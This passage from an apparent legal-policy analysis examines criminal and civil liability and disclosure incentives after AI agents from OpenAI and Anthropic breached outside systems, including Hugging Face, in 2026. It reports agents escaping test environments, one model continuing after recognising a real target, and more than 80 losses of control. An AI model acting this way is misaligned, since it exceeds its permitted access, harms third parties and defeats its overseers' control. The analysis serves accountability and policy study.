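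The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Another offence requires the person to act knowingly and with intent to defraud. One of the offences involving damage requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional.

A model is not a legal person, so prosecutors can't charge it. They can charge a company, but normally only for what its employees or other human representatives did in the course of their work, with the state of mind the offence requires. The law wouldn't necessarily treat a model's apparent intentions as the company's just because engineers call these systems agents.

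Whether Anthropic's three incidents look like accidents could depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. All three cases look like accidents if only the staff's knowledge counts, because the staff believed that the models had no internet access. But the Opus case would look like a knowing intrusion if a model's recorded reasoning counted as the company's knowledge.

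In OpenAI's case, prosecutors would have to look at the people who ran the test. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues in WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that switching off safeguards is a human decision. This is a good answer to the idea that nobody was responsible, and it could support a negligence claim. But removing safeguards for a test inside a closed environment does not by itself show that someone intended the model to enter another company's computers. An engineer who had deliberately aimed the agents at Hugging Face, however, would be in much the same position as someone using any other hacking tool.

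Prosecutors might instead argue that OpenAI was willfully blind. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs. Missing them would be careless, but ignoring them and letting the agents carry on could come close to knowing that the agents were breaking into somebody's computers. A court might still hold that OpenAI did not intend the break-ins. The strength of the argument depends on what OpenAI's staff knew before 19 July, which the outside reviewers did not examine.

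Channel NewsAsia suggests that the Justice Department could use hacking laws by arguing that a developer "recklessly or knowingly" allowed the misconduct. Knowledge might be enough with the right evidence, but recklessness alone would not be, because the Act requires intentional access.

### California's hacking law

California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The provision on causing access fits a developer better than the federal text does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, relied on that provision in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

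LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot use that defense, but LASST still has to show that someone at OpenAI knew what the models were doing.

The nonprofit, LASST, may also have trouble showing that it can sue, because the agents did not hack it and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says the state's Unfair Competition Law allows it to sue because it spent staff time and money responding to the incident. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

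### Could the Justice Department's leniency policy apply?

A developer whose agents have hacked someone may have misconduct to disclose, unlike the developer with the virus finding. It would need leniency only if prosecutors found criminal intent. To get leniency, it would have to show that it had disclosed the hack voluntarily, which includes coming forward before the Department knew about it.

OpenAI would probably have failed that test over Hugging Face. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. OpenAI could reply that investigators knew of the attack but not its source, but an investigation was still imminent or under way, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server. A near-miss agreement like the one with Extreme Networks would be more likely.

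Anthropic would have had a stronger claim because it found the breaches before the victims did, but it would have needed to tell federal prosecutors as well as the public. If American prosecutors took up the Medicare breach, they could also question whether a delay of at least ten days after discovery was reasonably prompt.

The policy therefore gives a developer a reason to report a breach early. How strong that reason is depends on how likely prosecutors are to find criminal intent. Based on the public evidence, such a finding doesn't seem very likely.

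### What happened after the companies spoke

Law enforcement was involved from the start, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. An OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement. The Australian government set up a task force to investigate the breaches and was considering whether they had broken Australian law. The 16 November reports by KPBS and Johnson (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) do not mention any criminal charges.

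Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but had little success by early September, according to Mission Local. Axios reported that month that Senator Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the agency's inquiry had started before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't be a penalty for that disclosure.

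SB 53 played little part. As Cal OES interprets the law's reporting threshold, OpenAI faced no penalty for not reporting the Hugging Face attack. An agency spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

States went to court under other laws. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party (The National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). His filing cites the Hugging Face and Australian breaches, as well as attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

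California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how securely it tested them. It wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the conduct. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, which can make a developer's published safety commitments enforceable.

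In the NPR report that KPBS carried, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

### Whether candour was punished

The California suit is the best example for supporters of use protection. According to KPBS, the state's allegations draw partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had begun to reveal voluntarily. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that any frank statement the company makes may be used against it in a complaint.

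California's complaint also gives that lawyer a reason not to recommend silence. In it, the state accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily redacted messages. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing, the state could still have cited the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had announced itself, and would have had a stronger claim that OpenAI concealed its part in the attack. Anthropic, which disclosed its breaches within a week of finding them, is not a named defendant, but that may be due more to the seriousness of the Hugging Face attack than to Anthropic's promptness.

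The lawsuits also came after most of the disclosures. When OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in July, they did not know how a state would use their words, so their decisions show how developers behaved when the legal risk was vague. Developers that discover breaches in 2027 will be able to read California's complaint before deciding what to disclose. If they disclose more slowly or in less detail, that would be better evidence that legal fear affects disclosure than anything from the summer of 2026.

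At the Australian hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's Dave Orr said his company would already notify Australian authorities within days. Although it is easy for a company to welcome a legal duty when a parliament is questioning it, one that expected reporting to ruin it would probably have been less willing.

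### The breaches nobody has counted

As with aviation reports, we can't tell from the known cases what share of breaches developers disclose. Some of the missing cases would be breaches that the developer deliberately kept quiet about, and others would be breaches it hadn't noticed, like Anthropic's between April and July.

Breaches found by outsiders can help estimate the share that a developer discloses. Suppose journalists and victims independently find ten breaches by one developer, which had already disclosed four of them. If those ten are typical, the developer discloses about 40% of its breaches. The real sample is too small and uneven to calculate this, but it does include failures to disclose, such as the German website case.

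The 80 losses of control provide a similar partial check, because they came out through a state investigation. KPBS describes the figure as higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. That suggests the voluntary record was incomplete. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid the rest from the people affected, since OpenAI had privately notified more than 100 organisations, and a loss of control during testing doesn't necessarily involve a breach of anyone else's systems.

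### Why a capability is easier to keep quiet

The victim of a breach may disclose it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. By the time OpenAI announced its role, Hugging Face's investigators were close to identifying OpenAI, so silence would have delayed discovery only briefly. The chance of discovery, *p* in the earlier notation, was close to 1. It was lower for Anthropic's breaches, but a victim could still have found the intrusion in its records at any time.

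The virus finding has no victim and leaves no trace on anyone else's computers. Before the Hugging Face attack, the same was true of the hacking ability of the model behind it. OpenAI describes the model as an internal research prototype never intended for release, so no customer would have tried it and no transparency report would have covered it. Without the breach, the public might never have known the model existed.

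Discovering a dangerous capability also carries less legal risk than a breach, so developers that admitted to hacking real companies might be expected to report a test result more readily. OpenAI's prompt announcement in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra fits that view. But OpenAI was preparing to sell Astra, so the announcement was partly an advertisement. A developer that shelves its virus-planning model lacks that commercial reason to report it, and there is no victim who might disclose it first.
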